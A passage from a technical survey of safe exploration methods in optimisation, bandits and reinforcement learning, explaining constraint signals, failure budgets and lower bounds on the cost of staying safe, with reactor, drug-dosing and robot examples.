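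Primal-dual methods usually violate the constraint while they search for the right multiplier. With a single constraint and a strongly convex objective, however, any multiplier above the optimal one gives a Lagrangian whose minimum is safe. SafePD therefore starts with a large multiplier and lowers it in each round by μ/(8L²) times the current constraint margin, where μ is the smallest curvature of the objective. The next minimum is then close enough to the current setting for the Lipschitz constant L to guarantee safety on the way there.

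For example, let the objective be (x − 3)²/2 and the constraint x ≤ 1. With multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is minimised at x = 3 − λ, so the optimal multiplier is 2. If the method starts from λ = 3 and x = 0, each round reduces the margin 1 − x by an eighth, leaving about 0.07 after 20 rounds.

When it can read gradients, SafePD needs on the order of 1/ε² readings in the strongly convex case, 1/ε⁴ in the convex case and 1/ε⁶ in the non-convex case. The last two cases require solving a modified, strongly convex problem or a sequence of them. When there are several constraints, Usmanova and Levy replace them with a smoothed version of their maximum. This multiplies each count by 1/ε, so SafePD loses its advantage over LB-SGD in the non-convex case.

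### When a local optimum is good enough

In some non-convex problems a nearly stationary point is also nearly optimal. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) applies LB-SGD to policies, which are rules for choosing actions in a system that changes over time. If the policy's parameters have enough influence on its actions and the policy class is rich enough, the shortfall from the best policy is at most a multiple of the barrier's gradient plus small error terms, so the search cannot end at a poor local optimum. The method needs about 1/ε⁶ samples. With high probability, every policy it moves to is safe, meaning that the expected total cost stays within its limit, although a single run may exceed it.

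Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this result to cases where people give only yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a language model's answer is harmless. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, estimates the margin from the share of "yes" judgments, which requires knowing how the two are related. It estimates gradients by slightly changing the policy's parameters and comparing the results. Both policies run with the same random seed, so most of the difference comes from the change rather than chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the altered policies are also safe with high probability, whereas Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers only the main sequence of policies.

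ZO-LBPG needs about 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ runs and 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ human judgments. The second term in the number of judgments is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/d⁵, so the leading terms are independent of d, as Chen and colleagues describe them, only for very small ε. With eight parameters (d = 8) and ε = 0.1, the two judgment terms are 100 million and about 330 billion, ignoring constants.

### Continuous adjustment

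Extremum seeking, an older control technique, applies the same idea without separate rounds. The controller adds a small, fast oscillation to the input and infers the slope from the system's response. *Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control* (Wang, McNamee and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2026) adds a log barrier to the cost. It proves that the system stays within a safety margin if the oscillation is fast enough, and that it settles near the barrier's minimum if it starts nearby. *Generalized Multi-Constraint Extremum Seeking* (2025) handles several unknown constraints, including equalities, and proves convergence from a wider range of starting points. It guarantees "practical" constraint satisfaction, which allows a small error that depends on tuning, so an operator would again have to set a strict limit slightly lower.

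## What different constraint signals reveal

Most of the proofs so far assume that each trial returns a number, g(x) plus noise, as a thermometer would. Many systems provide less information. A patient may report only whether a stimulus hurt, and a robot that falls over may return no measurement. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the difficulty as learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them. A learner can do this from its own trials only if the signals it receives at safe settings change as the safety margin shrinks.

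If the error in a numerical reading never exceeds a known amount E, a single reading y at x can certify new settings. The constraint value at x is at most y + E, and the Lipschitz rule limits how much that value can rise between x and another setting. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) does this for several constraints at once and uses a Gaussian process only to choose among the certified settings. The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it no longer holds if the assumed Lipschitz constant is too small or if any reading is off by more than E.

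### Yes-or-no signals

People often cannot give a number for how safe something is. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) points out that human feedback on safety is often just a label, "safe" or "unsafe".

Suppose the reactor has no thermometer, only a warning light that comes on exactly when the temperature passes the critical level. The light is off whether the margin is 3 degrees or 0.01 degrees. An unlit light therefore shows only that g(x) ≤ 0, so the upper bound at x is 0 and the Lipschitz rule certifies no point other than x. Repeating the trial at x adds no information, and the signal changes only once the reactor has overheated.

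Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, compare yes-or-no labels with numerical readings in a one-dimensional example. Even if the learner assumes that the constraint is linear, exact labels do not show whether the points between those labelled safe and those labelled unsafe are safe. Numerical readings, though noisy, leave doubt only near the limit, because the learner can fit a line to them and extend it.

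The SABRE algorithm asks an expert about actions that the learner has not tried. For example, a cleaning robot can stop at the top of the stairs and later ask its owner whether rolling forward would have been safe. SABRE seeks out situations in which the remaining candidate safety rules disagree, taking only actions that all of them allow, and asks the expert for labels between runs. It is certain never to take an unsafe action, provided that the expert is always right, the true rule is among the candidates, and the learner starts with a policy that is always safe.

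### How much a noisy alarm reveals

A less reliable light can be more useful. Suppose the chance of an alarm rises smoothly with g:

P(alarm) = p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

The light now comes on in 27 per cent of trials at g = −1 and in 5 per cent at g = −3, so the operator can estimate the margin from the alarm rate without crossing the limit.

Fisher information measures how precisely readings can determine an unknown number. If each of n independent readings carries information I, a good estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(nI). A numerical reading with a noise standard deviation of 1 carries I = 1. A yes-or-no reading carries (dp/dg)²/(p(1 − p)), which equals p(1 − p) here because the slope of this curve, dp/dg, is also p(1 − p). The table gives the results, with the number of yes-or-no readings needed for a standard error of 0.25 degrees. The same precision would take 16 numerical readings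 in every row.

| g | Chance of an alarm | Yes-or-no readings worth one numerical reading | Readings for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 64 |
| −1 | 27% | 5.1 | 81 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 22 | 354 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 150 | 2,407 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 352,000 |

In each of the last three rows, the operator is in effect waiting for 16 or 17 alarms, and alarms become rarer further inside the safe region.

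Showing only that the present setting is safe takes far fewer readings. At the limit, the light would come on half the time, so seven trials in a row without an alarm would have a probability below 1 per cent. But the operator needs to know the size of the margin to decide how far to move. Showing with the same confidence that the margin is at least 2 degrees takes 37 trials in a row without an alarm, and at g = −3 the chance of such a run is only about one in six.

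A sharper alarm gives more information near the limit but less far inside the safe region. Replacing g with g/0.5 in the formula makes the alarm rate change twice as fast around the limit. One yes-or-no reading at the limit then gives as much information as one numerical reading, but at g = −3 it takes about 101 yes-or-no readings to match one numerical reading, instead of 22. Sharpening the alarm further eventually gives the exact light, which gives no information inside the safe region.

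The operator must also know the alarm curve. Suppose the light follows the sharper curve but the operator assumes the original one. At a margin of 1 degree the light comes on in 12 per cent of trials, so the operator concludes that the margin is 2 degrees. More readings would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

*Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) combines yes-or-no feedback with a growing certified set. Its appendix describes a learner that starts from a seed set and fits a logistic model with a kernel. The learner tries only points where the model certifies that the chance of a favourable answer is at least h. As with SafeOpt, it can cover at most a reachable part of the safe region. With h = 0.9, up to one trial in ten may still get an unfavourable answer. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether such an answer is a false alarm or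 a real failure.

### A general condition on the signal

Sridharan and Yoo's general algorithm can use any signal from which the constraint can be predicted with a total squared error below a known limit. Ordinary regression achieves this when the signal is a number with well-behaved noise, and logistic regression does so when the signal is the noisy alarm.

For yes-or-no signals, their proof requires the alarm probability to rise with g at a slope of at least some positive λ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error is at most

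(4/λ) · (regret of the prediction method) + ((16 + 24λ)/λ²) · ln(4 ln T/δ),

where regret means the extra prediction loss compared with the best candidate constraint function. Their constraint values lie between −1 and 1. On that range the logistic curve is flattest at the two ends, where its slope is 0.197, so 1/λ is 5.1, the same figure as in the table's row for g = −1. The exact light has a slope of zero everywhere except at the limit itself, so the formula gives no finite bound for it.

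### Seeing only which limit was picked

Sridharan and Yoo also consider a system with m constraints in which the learner sees only the name of one constraint, picked at random with probability proportional to e^(gᵢ), so the most violated constraint is the most likely pick. For example, an inspector might name whichever reactor limit, temperature or pressure, seemed most worrying during a run. Sridharan and Yoo state that logistic regression on these picks is enough for their regret bounds.

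However, under this formula the picks depend only on differences between the constraint values. If g is −3 for temperature and −2 for pressure, the inspector names pressure 73 per cent of the time. If the values are +1 and +2, the percentage is the same, even though the reactor violates both limits. Linear constraints with known thresholds have the same problem, because adding the same vector to every constraint's weights does not change the pick probabilities at any setting. The learner therefore needs outside knowledge to fix the overall level, such as the true value of one constraint.

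Letting the inspector answer "neither", with a fixed value of 0, would also solve the problem. The inspector would then answer "neither" 84 per cent of the time in the safe case and 9 per cent in the unsafe case. With a single constraint, this signal is identical to the noisy alarm.

### Signals that arrive only with a crash

Stenger and colleagues use the term crash constraint for problems in which a failed trial returns no performance value, only the fact that it failed. A common remedy is to enter a fixed penalty as the result of each crash. They warn that this can produce a jump at the edge of the crash region, which a Gaussian process models poorly. They add that choosing a penalty that avoids this jump may take considerable expertise.

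*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) avoids the penalty. Its four-legged robot returns a motor current reading when it lands a jump, but only "failed" when it falls. The threshold c above which the current is too high isn't known in advance, so the model estimates it together with the constraint function. The model treats the reading from a successful jump as a noisy measurement of a value below c, and treats every value above c as equally compatible with a failure.

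Successful jumps show how the current varies with the controller settings, but not where the limit, c, lies. If jumps at 5, 6 and 7 amps succeed, c is probably above 7, but the successes alone can't show whether it is 8 or 80. Only a fall gives an upper bound. The search weighs the expected improvement at each setting against the probability of success. It starts from a random setting and has no guarantee against failure. Marco and colleagues intend it for robots whose failures are "undesired but not catastrophic".

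The number of failures can still be small. In one example from *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), a learner collected 196 samples over 20 episodes and failed four times, with the last failure in episode 15.

### Limits on the average and limits on each outcome

If the alarms come from real temperature fluctuations rather than a faulty light, the reactor overheats in 27 per cent of runs at g = −1. A limit on the average temperature would allow this.

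Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, instead limit the cost that actually occurs in each round. Their main example is a drug whose side effects become both stronger and less predictable as the dose a rises. They model the cost as

C = ρ(a) · (c + ξ),

where ρ is a known response curve that rises from 0 to 1, c depends on the patient in an unknown way, and ξ is noise of size κ. The dose multiplies the noise as well as the average. To keep C at or below a limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

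ρ(a) · (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Here the allowance for noise grows with the dose. If the noise did not depend on the dose, the doctor could lower the limit by a fixed amount instead. Suppose ρ(a) = a, c = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 1.

| Requirement | Largest dose allowed |
|---|---|
| The expected cost is at most 1 | 0.50 |
| The cost in each round is at most 1, with probability 99% per round | 0.20 |
| All costs in 10,000 rounds are at most 1, with probability 99% overall | 0.14 |

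At a dose of 0.5, symmetric noise would put the cost over the limit in half of all rounds. The rule is also somewhat stricter than necessary for normal noise, because it has to cover every noise distribution with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With normal noise, the failure rate at a dose of 0.2 would be about 0.1 per cent, not 1 per cent.

The algorithm doesn't know c, so it uses an upper confidence bound instead. Dragazis and Pacchiano distinguish δ, the chance of a bad outcome in one round even if the estimate is right, from δ′, the chance that the estimates are wrong. More data narrow the bound on c but don't reduce the patient's own variability, so the allowance for that variability never shrinks.

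The proven regret bound is of order d√T for linear costs and rewards. It doesn't depend on δ, because it compares the algorithm with the best dose under the same strict rule. In the example, the loss from giving 0.2 instead of 0.5 therefore does not count as regret. In the paper's experiments, the cost exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds, compared with 13 to 24 per cent for a method that limits only the expected cost. Most of this difference comes from the stricter requirement.

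The method needs no separate seed set, since a dose of zero has zero cost and known limits on the patient data and on c give a first range of safe positive doses. It requires a valid upper bound on κ, the correct curve ρ, and noise that shrinks in proportion to ρ. The noise condition matters for learning as well as safety. Dividing an observed cost by ρ(a) gives c + ξ, so in this model a tiny dose gives as much information about c as a large one. A real blood test also has error that does not shrink with the dose. If that error is 0.1, dividing by ρ(a) = 0.05 turns it into an error of 2, twice the size of κ.

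### Noise with an unusual distribution

Most proofs assume noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, with the same bound on its size at every setting. Radar measurements and network delays can break both assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* instead assumes that the operator can draw samples from the noise distribution, for example with a simulator of the sensor.

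In each round t the method draws m samples of the noise and uses the largest absolute value, ε̄ₜ, as a bound on the real error. For one measured quantity, m must satisfy

(1 − ν)^m ≤ 6κ/(π²t²).

Here κ is the accepted chance that the samples are misleading (in the drug example it was the noise size), and ν is the chance that a new error exceeds the bound even when the samples are not misleading. The paper uses ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, which requires 71 samples in round 1 and 158 in round 100. Drawing them usually takes little effort because they come from a computer, not the reactor.

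This guarantee covers each error separately, but a confidence interval depends on all the errors so far. With ν = 0.1, the chance that 100 independent errors all stay within their bounds could be as low as 0.003 per cent. The interval requires only that the combined size of the errors stay below that of the bounds. This is much more likely, but the paper does not prove how likely.

This generality makes learning slow. The multiplier in the confidence bounds contains the square root of the sum of all the squared ε̄ₜ, so it grows at least as fast as √t. If the operator repeats a trial at one setting, the model's uncertainty falls as 1/√t and the two effects cancel. The interval never becomes much narrower than ε̄ on either side, however many readings the operator takes. For normal noise, the largest of 71 samples is typically about 2.6 standard deviations, so repeated readings cannot certify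 a smaller margin. Ordinary bounds do not have this limit, because they rely on independent errors averaging out.

For the same reason, the paper's theorem that the search stops near the best reachable setting assumes a condition on the multiplier's growth that the paper does not prove. The paper reports that the multiplier stayed below √t in one simulated robot-arm experiment.

Another simulation used heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting. The scenario method stayed safe, while standard bounds led to violations. But the standard method's noise parameter was 0.00001, far below the noise at most settings, so the test shows the harm from a badly wrong noise level more than the harm from heavy tails.

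### Constraints that nobody can observe

In medicine, a new treatment is often acceptable only if the patient does not fare much worse than under the standard one. The doctor sees the result of the treatment given, but never what the other would have done for the same patient at the same time. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, treat this as a safety constraint. If Y is the outcome, with higher values better, and ω is the accepted loss, then in the notation used here

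g(x) = Y(standard) − Y(x) − ω.

The method replaces the unobserved Y(standard) with an upper bound U that exceeds it with probability at least 1 − ε. U is a prediction from earlier patients plus an allowance based on the prediction errors for other patients (conformal calibration). Suppose the standard drug is predicted to lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, the allowance is 5 and ω is 3. The new drug must then lower it by at least 12 + 5 − 3 = 14 points. A reduction of 13 points counts as a violation, even though it exceeds the 12 points predicted for the standard drug.

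The method limits the share of patients for whom the constraint fails to α, and does not aim for zero. Because U is sometimes too low, the algorithm has to aim for a stricter rate,

α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, α′ is about 0.04. If the constraint contains four estimated quantities, each with ε = 0.01, their error probabilities add up and α′ falls to about 0.01. The algorithm can always fall back on the standard treatment, but if the allowance is large and ω is small, it may do this so often that it learns little about the alternatives.

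The proof assumes that the earlier patients, after reweighting, are representative of the new ones. If Hospital B treats older people than Hospital A, the method can give A's older patients more weight. It cannot correct for a difference that neither hospital recorded, such as how long the patients had been ill. Only patients who receive the standard treatment can expose the resulting error, because results from the new treatment contain no information about the standard one. Avery and colleagues' algorithm therefore gives the standard treatment at every second step when the population drifts.

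The method was tested on a chemical reaction simulator, which can compute both outcomes, and on film ratings. Apparent violations occurred at a rate below α, and only a few were real. When the weights were deliberately set wrong, U fell short of the true outcome more often than ε allows, and the shortfall grew with the error in the weights.

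## What staying safe costs in samples

Staying safe can have three drawbacks for an operator. Certifying a setting takes readings. Some good settings may stay out of reach however many readings the operator takes. Until the certified set has grown, the reactor produces less than it would at the best safe setting. One drawback can be small while another is large. For example, an operator who never leaves the seed set takes no readings for certification but may lose output in every round.

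Only a lower bound can show that the extra trials or regret from staying safe are unavoidable. It is a proof that every method with the same safety guarantee needs at least a certain number of trials or has at least a certain regret. Most proofs so far give upper bounds, which limit the trials or regret of one particular method.

### Why an upper bound does not settle the cost

The upper bound on the number of trials SafeOpt needs grows with the number of reachable settings because the proof, as Berkenkamp and colleagues give it, allows a full stage of learning before each enlargement of the certified set. An upper bound does not prove that a larger region must take longer to search. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) point out in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* that the SafeOpt and StageOpt papers contain no lower bound.

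A better proof can remove a factor from a regret bound without changing the algorithm. S-OPS is a zero-violation algorithm for decision problems with several steps, and it mixes each strategy it proposes with a known safe one. The first analysis of S-OPS, in 2025, gave a regret bound of about √T/b² for b below 1, where b is the margin of the known safe strategy. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) reduce this to √T/b, which is ten times lower at b = 0.1. They weight the uncertainty about each proposed strategy by the probability that S-OPS actually uses it, whereas the first analysis counted that uncertainty in full every round.

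Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, describe an algorithm that first samples inside a known safe set until it can certify the best option. This phase adds a term to their upper bound on the number of samples. But they write that the lower bound with safety constraints "is not clear", so another algorithm might avoid the extra term.

### Good settings that stay out of reach

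Sridharan and Yoo prove that some problems defeat every safe method. Suppose a set P of settings has three properties:

- every setting in P is safe;
- for every setting outside P, some candidate constraint function agrees with the true g throughout P but makes that setting unsafe;
- every setting in P is worse than the best safe setting by at least c.

Even if the operator has P as the seed set and knows the exact value of g at every point of P, the operator still cannot leave P. Trying a setting outside P would break the safety guarantee under the other candidate function, and no reading taken inside P can rule that function out. The operator therefore loses at least c in every round, so regret is at least cT.

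The reactor with an unsafe band between feed rates of 12 and 13 is such a case if the candidates include a function that matches g up to 12 and is unsafe at every higher rate. If a rate of 14 yields 2 tonnes more per round than a rate of 12, the operator loses at least 200 tonnes in 100 rounds and 2,000 in 1,000, however accurate the readings are.

The result also explains why Sridharan and Yoo's general algorithm depends on a good mapping from optimistic proposals to certified settings. For a fixed loss and constraint readings with normal noise, they show under some further conditions that if no adequate mapping exists, then a set like P exists. The argument works only in the limit of a very long run, because the operator would need endless readings to know g exactly on P. It therefore gives no number of trials for a run of fixed length.

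A simple example is the linear constraint ⟨a, x⟩ ≤ 0, where the unknown weights a have length at most 1 and only x = 0 is known to be safe. A reading at x = 0 is pure noise, because ⟨a, 0⟩ is zero whatever the weights are. Any other x would be unsafe if the weights pointed in its direction. The certified set therefore never grows beyond x = 0. Without the safety requirement, ordinary regression and gradient descent could easily solve the problem.

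The example lacks the margin at zero that supplies the first safe trials in the other linear problems and in the drug model of Dragazis and Pacchiano.

However, doing nothing does not always leave a margin. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2022) gives the example of a drug that patients can take only with a proportional dose of a second drug, which controls its side effects. The constraint has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0, where x₁ and x₂ are the two doses. Giving neither drug makes the left side exactly zero, which satisfies the constraint but leaves no margin.

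### The readings needed to locate a limit

Certification has a cost even when trials are harmless. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves this for a learner that may sample any action in any state, with all rewards equal to zero. The learner has nothing to optimise and only has to return a policy that is exactly safe, with probability at least 2/3. In the hardest problems of this kind, the number of samples is at least a constant times

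(states × actions × effective time horizon)/ρ²,

where ρ measures how much margin the problem leaves. Halving ρ therefore quadruples the samples, as in the earlier calculation for repeated readings. There it described one way of certifying a setting, whereas here no method can do better.

Wang and colleagues study safe best-arm identification, a task closer to a clinical trial. (An "arm" is an option in the bandit literature.) A scientist wants to know which of several drugs works best at its highest safe dose.

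- A dose a of drug i has an average effect of aθᵢ and an average side effect of aμᵢ. Both θᵢ and μᵢ are positive and unknown.
- A dose is safe if its average side effect is at most τ, so the highest safe dose is τ/μᵢ.
- rᵢ = θᵢ/μᵢ is the effect gained per unit of side effect. At the highest safe dose, the effect is τrᵢ.
- Δᵢ = τ(r* − rᵢ) is the amount by which drug i falls short of the best drug, whose ratio is r*.
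- Each trial returns noisy readings of the effect and the side effect, both with a standard deviation of 1.

If the scientist accepts a probability δ of naming the wrong drug, and safety is the only limit on the dose, the expected number of trials is at least

(2/3) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σᵢ (1 + r*² + rᵢ²)/Δᵢ²,

where the sum runs over every drug except the best. The 1 in the numerator is the cost of comparing effects, which is also present without a safety limit. The squared ratios are the cost of locating each drug's highest safe dose. An error of one unit in the side-effect reading at that dose shifts the estimate of the drug's best safe effect by rᵢ units, so a drug with a large rᵢ needs many readings.

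Suppose drugs A and B have best safe effects of 3 and 2, and δ = 0.01. The gap is 1 in both rows of the table, but the limit τ differs.

| Side-effect limit τ | Ratios of A and B | Trials for comparing effects | Trials for locating the limits | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

In the first row, the noise is as large as the limit, and more than nine tenths of the trials go into finding the highest safe doses. In the second row, the limit is ten times the noise, and finding those doses takes almost no trials.

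Wang and colleagues prove the bound for a learner that may use every safe dose from the beginning, although it is not told that these doses are safe. A learner that must certify each dose before trying it can do no better, but the bound does not show how much worse it must do.

The SafeBAI-Linear algorithm starts each drug at a known safe dose, repeatedly raises the dose to the highest level it can certify as safe, and drops a drug once another is certain to be better. Higher doses make effects and side effects larger relative to the noise, so the algorithm learns faster as the certified range grows. When no drug's maximum available dose is safe, the number of trials it needs matches the lower bound up to constants, logarithms and a term that does not depend on the gaps between drugs. Certifying every dose therefore adds relatively little to the number of trials when the drugs are very similar.

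When two drugs are easy to distinguish, the extra term can be much larger than the main term. If the starting doses in the first row of the table have side effects of 0.01, the extra term is about 64,000 before constants and logarithms, compared with 14 for the main term. This is again only an upper bound, and no one has proved that a safe trial of two such different drugs has to be anywhere near that long.

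### Identification when trials may be unsafe

With high probability, SafeBAI-Linear uses only safe doses. BESIDE, the algorithm in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022), also looks for the best safe option, but it may try unsafe options freely along the way, and its final answer may exceed the limit by up to ε. BESIDE is suited to simulators, or to labelling data for a classifier that is not yet in use.

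BESIDE can try any option, so it can reject each one by showing either that it is unsafe or that it is worse than a safe option, whichever is easier. The following example adds numbers to one from the BESIDE paper. Readings are counted in units of 1/(distance)², ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Option | Position relative to the limit | Value compared with A | Easier task | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
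| A | 0.5 inside | – | Show that it is safe | 4 |
| B | 0.5 outside | 0.01 lower | Show that it is unsafe | 4 |
| C | 0.01 outside | 0.5 lower | Show that it is worse than A | 4 |

It would take 10,000 readings to show that B is worse than A, and 10,000 to show that C is unsafe. A learner that had to stay safe could not take any readings of B or C, so it would have to judge them from whatever it could learn by sampling A.

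For linear rewards and constraints with d parameters, BESIDE needs at most about d/ε² readings, times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the numbers of options and constraints. Camilleri and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, finding the best safe option is no harder than finding the best option while ignoring safety. Nearly all the extra difficulty of safe optimisation must therefore come from restricting the trials rather than from requiring the answer to be safe.

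Determining which options are safe before comparing them can waste readings. In simulations with up to 100 options, a method that did this needed up to about twice as many readings as BESIDE.

### The output lost while learning

An operator who cares about every round needs lower bounds on regret. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) describes the difficulty of a problem with a linear constraint by the known safe action's margin and how far its reward falls short of the maximum. Gangrade and Saligrama note that the factor in their own regret bound, 1 + (reward gap)/(margin), appears in all known bounds for zero violation in such problems, and they interpret it as the "price" of always being safe. These are also upper bounds, so the factor might have been an artefact of the proofs.

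Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, show that, in a related problem, a similar ratio is unavoidable. The learner chooses among a few options, the losses may change arbitrarily, and the expected cost of each round's randomised strategy must stay within a limit. The learner already knows the strategy with the largest margin, ρ. For every algorithm, worst-case regret is at least of order

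(Δ/ρ)√T + √(ωT).

Here Δ is the typical difference in loss between the known safe strategy and the best one, and ω is the best strategy's average loss per round. The first term comes from the safety requirement, and the second from the ordinary difficulty of learning which option is best. With T = 10,000, ρ = 0.1, Δ = 0.5 and ω = 0.25, the terms are 500 and 50, ignoring constants. If the safe strategy were only 0.05 worse than the best one, the first term would fall to 50.

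An operator seldom knows the strategy with the largest margin. Zuo and Stradi therefore distinguish the known strategy's margin b from the largest achievable margin ρ (they write d for b). They prove that any method which satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability must, on some problem, have regret of order

√T/ρ + 1/(bρ).

The √T/ρ term comes from two nearly identical problems. The highest-reward action lies exactly at the limit in one and about 1/√T above it in the other, a difference too small to detect in T rounds. To be safe in both, the learner must choose a safer, lower-reward action with probability of about 1/(ρ√T). This caution is unnecessary in the first problem, where it reduces the total reward over T rounds by about √T/ρ. With T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the learner uses the safer action in about a tenth of all rounds.

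The 1/(bρ) term comes from a case with two profitable actions, one safe by a margin of ρ and the other unsafe. The learner is not told which is which. To stay safe either way, it can use these actions in only about b/ρ of rounds, and telling them apart takes about 1/ρ² uses. With b = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the learner needs about 100 uses but can make only about one every ten rounds, so it mostly plays the known safe strategy for about 1,000 rounds.

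Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. It first searches for a strategy with a larger margin than the known safe strategy, mixing each candidate with the safe one so that the combination stays within the limit. The search stops once one strategy's guaranteed margin is at least half the largest margin still consistent with the data. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with that strategy in place of the original one. With the same b and ρ, the rates are as follows.

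| Rounds | S-OPS with the original safe strategy | MA-OPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |

Finding a safer starting point before looking for profit can therefore help, especially in a long run. But these results bound only the expected cost, so they do not apply directly to a reactor that must never overheat.

### What tolerating violations gains

The clearest gain from letting a learner cross the limit is that it can escape from a set like P. Sridharan and Yoo show that such a learner can play the proposals from the optimistic set without converting them into certified settings. Its regret is no higher than that of a learning method that ignores safety, and for linear constraints the sum of g(xₜ) is at most about d√T, up to logarithmic factors. A limit on such a sum over the whole run is called a long-term constraint. In their example where only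 x = 0 is known to be safe, the learner tries other settings and soon learns the weights.

Allowing a very small violation is not enough to lower regret. Zuo and Stradi cite a proof that the √T/ρ bound holds for every method whose cumulative violation grows more slowly than √T. The pair of nearly identical problems shows why. A learner that accepts an overshoot of 1/√T in every round no longer needs the safer action, but its violations add up to √T. Genalti and colleagues' algorithm for soft constraints accepts a cumulative violation of order √T, and its regret has no 1/ρ factor. In the numerical example above, it would avoid the regret of 500 due to staying safe but have a total violation of about 100, again ignoring constants and the number of options.

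Gangrade and colleagues study the trade-off between reward and safety when rewards and constraints are linear. They measure lost reward by positive regret and constraint overshoots by cumulative violation, so good rounds don't offset bad ones. They prove that no method can keep both totals well below √T over T rounds on every problem, even when clearly wrong settings are easy to rule out.

The proof needs only one control, x, which the operator wants to set as high as possible between 0 and 1, subject to ax ≤ 0.25, where a is either 0.495 or 0.505. The highest safe setting is then about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. With noise of size 1, 10,000 readings are not enough to distinguish the two cases reliably. Over those readings, an operator who always plays 0.495 loses about 100 units of output in total if 0.505 was safe, and one who always plays 0.505 exceeds the limit by a total of about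 50 if it was unsafe. The uncertainty about the limit remains even when overshoots are tolerated, but the operator can then choose whether to risk losing output or exceeding the limit.

The DOSS algorithm accepts constraint violations in exchange for less lost output. It is doubly optimistic, meaning that it assumes the most favourable plausible rewards and constraints, and plays the setting that then looks best. Under mild conditions, its lost output over T rounds grows only as (ln T)², while its violations grow as √T up to logarithmic factors. Methods that allow no violations have lost output of order √T.

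DOSS loses little output because it always chooses a corner of its estimated region, and with d controls the best setting lies at a corner where d limits meet. It can choose the wrong combination of limits, but the number of rounds in which it does so grows only as (ln T)². When it has the right combination, its optimistic estimates place the corner level with or beyond the true one, so it loses no output. The same optimism means that DOSS may sit slightly over the limit for most of the run.

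In a simulation with two controls and 10,000 rounds, DOSS lost almost no output on average, and it usually chose a wrong combination in fewer than 1 per cent of rounds. Its total overshoot was just over a quarter of the output lost by Safe-LTS, a zero-violation method. Whether DOSS is the better choice depends on how much damage a unit of overshoot does. DOSS also needs a lot of computation. With d controls and U unknown limits, the practical version solves (2d)^(U+1) optimisation problems per round, which is 16 for two controls and one limit but 64 million for ten controls and five limits.

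DOSS needs no known safe setting, which Gangrade and colleagues count as a major advantage. They object that regret bounds for zero-violation methods leave out the sampling needed to find the first safe setting and measure its margin. For a new drug or an untested machine, the amount of sampling left out could be larger than anything in the bounds.

Learning which actions are unsafe adds to regret even when violations are allowed. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* for problems with several steps and no known safe policy. Their lower bound on regret includes a term for the difficulty of ruling out unsafe actions. But constraints can also make learning easier if they exclude the actions with the most unpredictable results, because the rewards of the remaining policies then vary less and the learner needs fewer trials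 to compare them.

Tolerating some violations also fails if an adversary chooses both the losses and the constraints. Genalti and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mannor and colleagues that no method can keep both regret and cumulative violation growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, in this case. Results for adversarial constraints avoid this by measuring regret against an easier benchmark, such as the best setting that is safe in every round.

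### Failure budgets

A failure budget caps how many times the operator may cross the limit, however large each overshoot is. Suppose the reactor has 100 possible feed rates, every rate above some unknown point is unsafe, and the only signal is a warning light that is always right. The table gives the number of trials the best search needs in the worst case to find the highest safe rate.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed at most |
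|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 |

An operator who is allowed only one failure has to raise the rate one step at a time. If two are allowed, the operator can take large steps until the light comes on, then return to the last safe rate and take small steps from there. Allowing more than two failures saves few additional samples. The calculation assumes that the reactor survives each failure unchanged.

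Cumulative violation can be low even when there are many failures. In the earlier example, the operator who always plays 0.505 may cross the limit 10,000 times, by about 0.005 each time. DOSS would therefore be a poor choice when the number of failures is strictly limited.

### When an overshoot is acceptable

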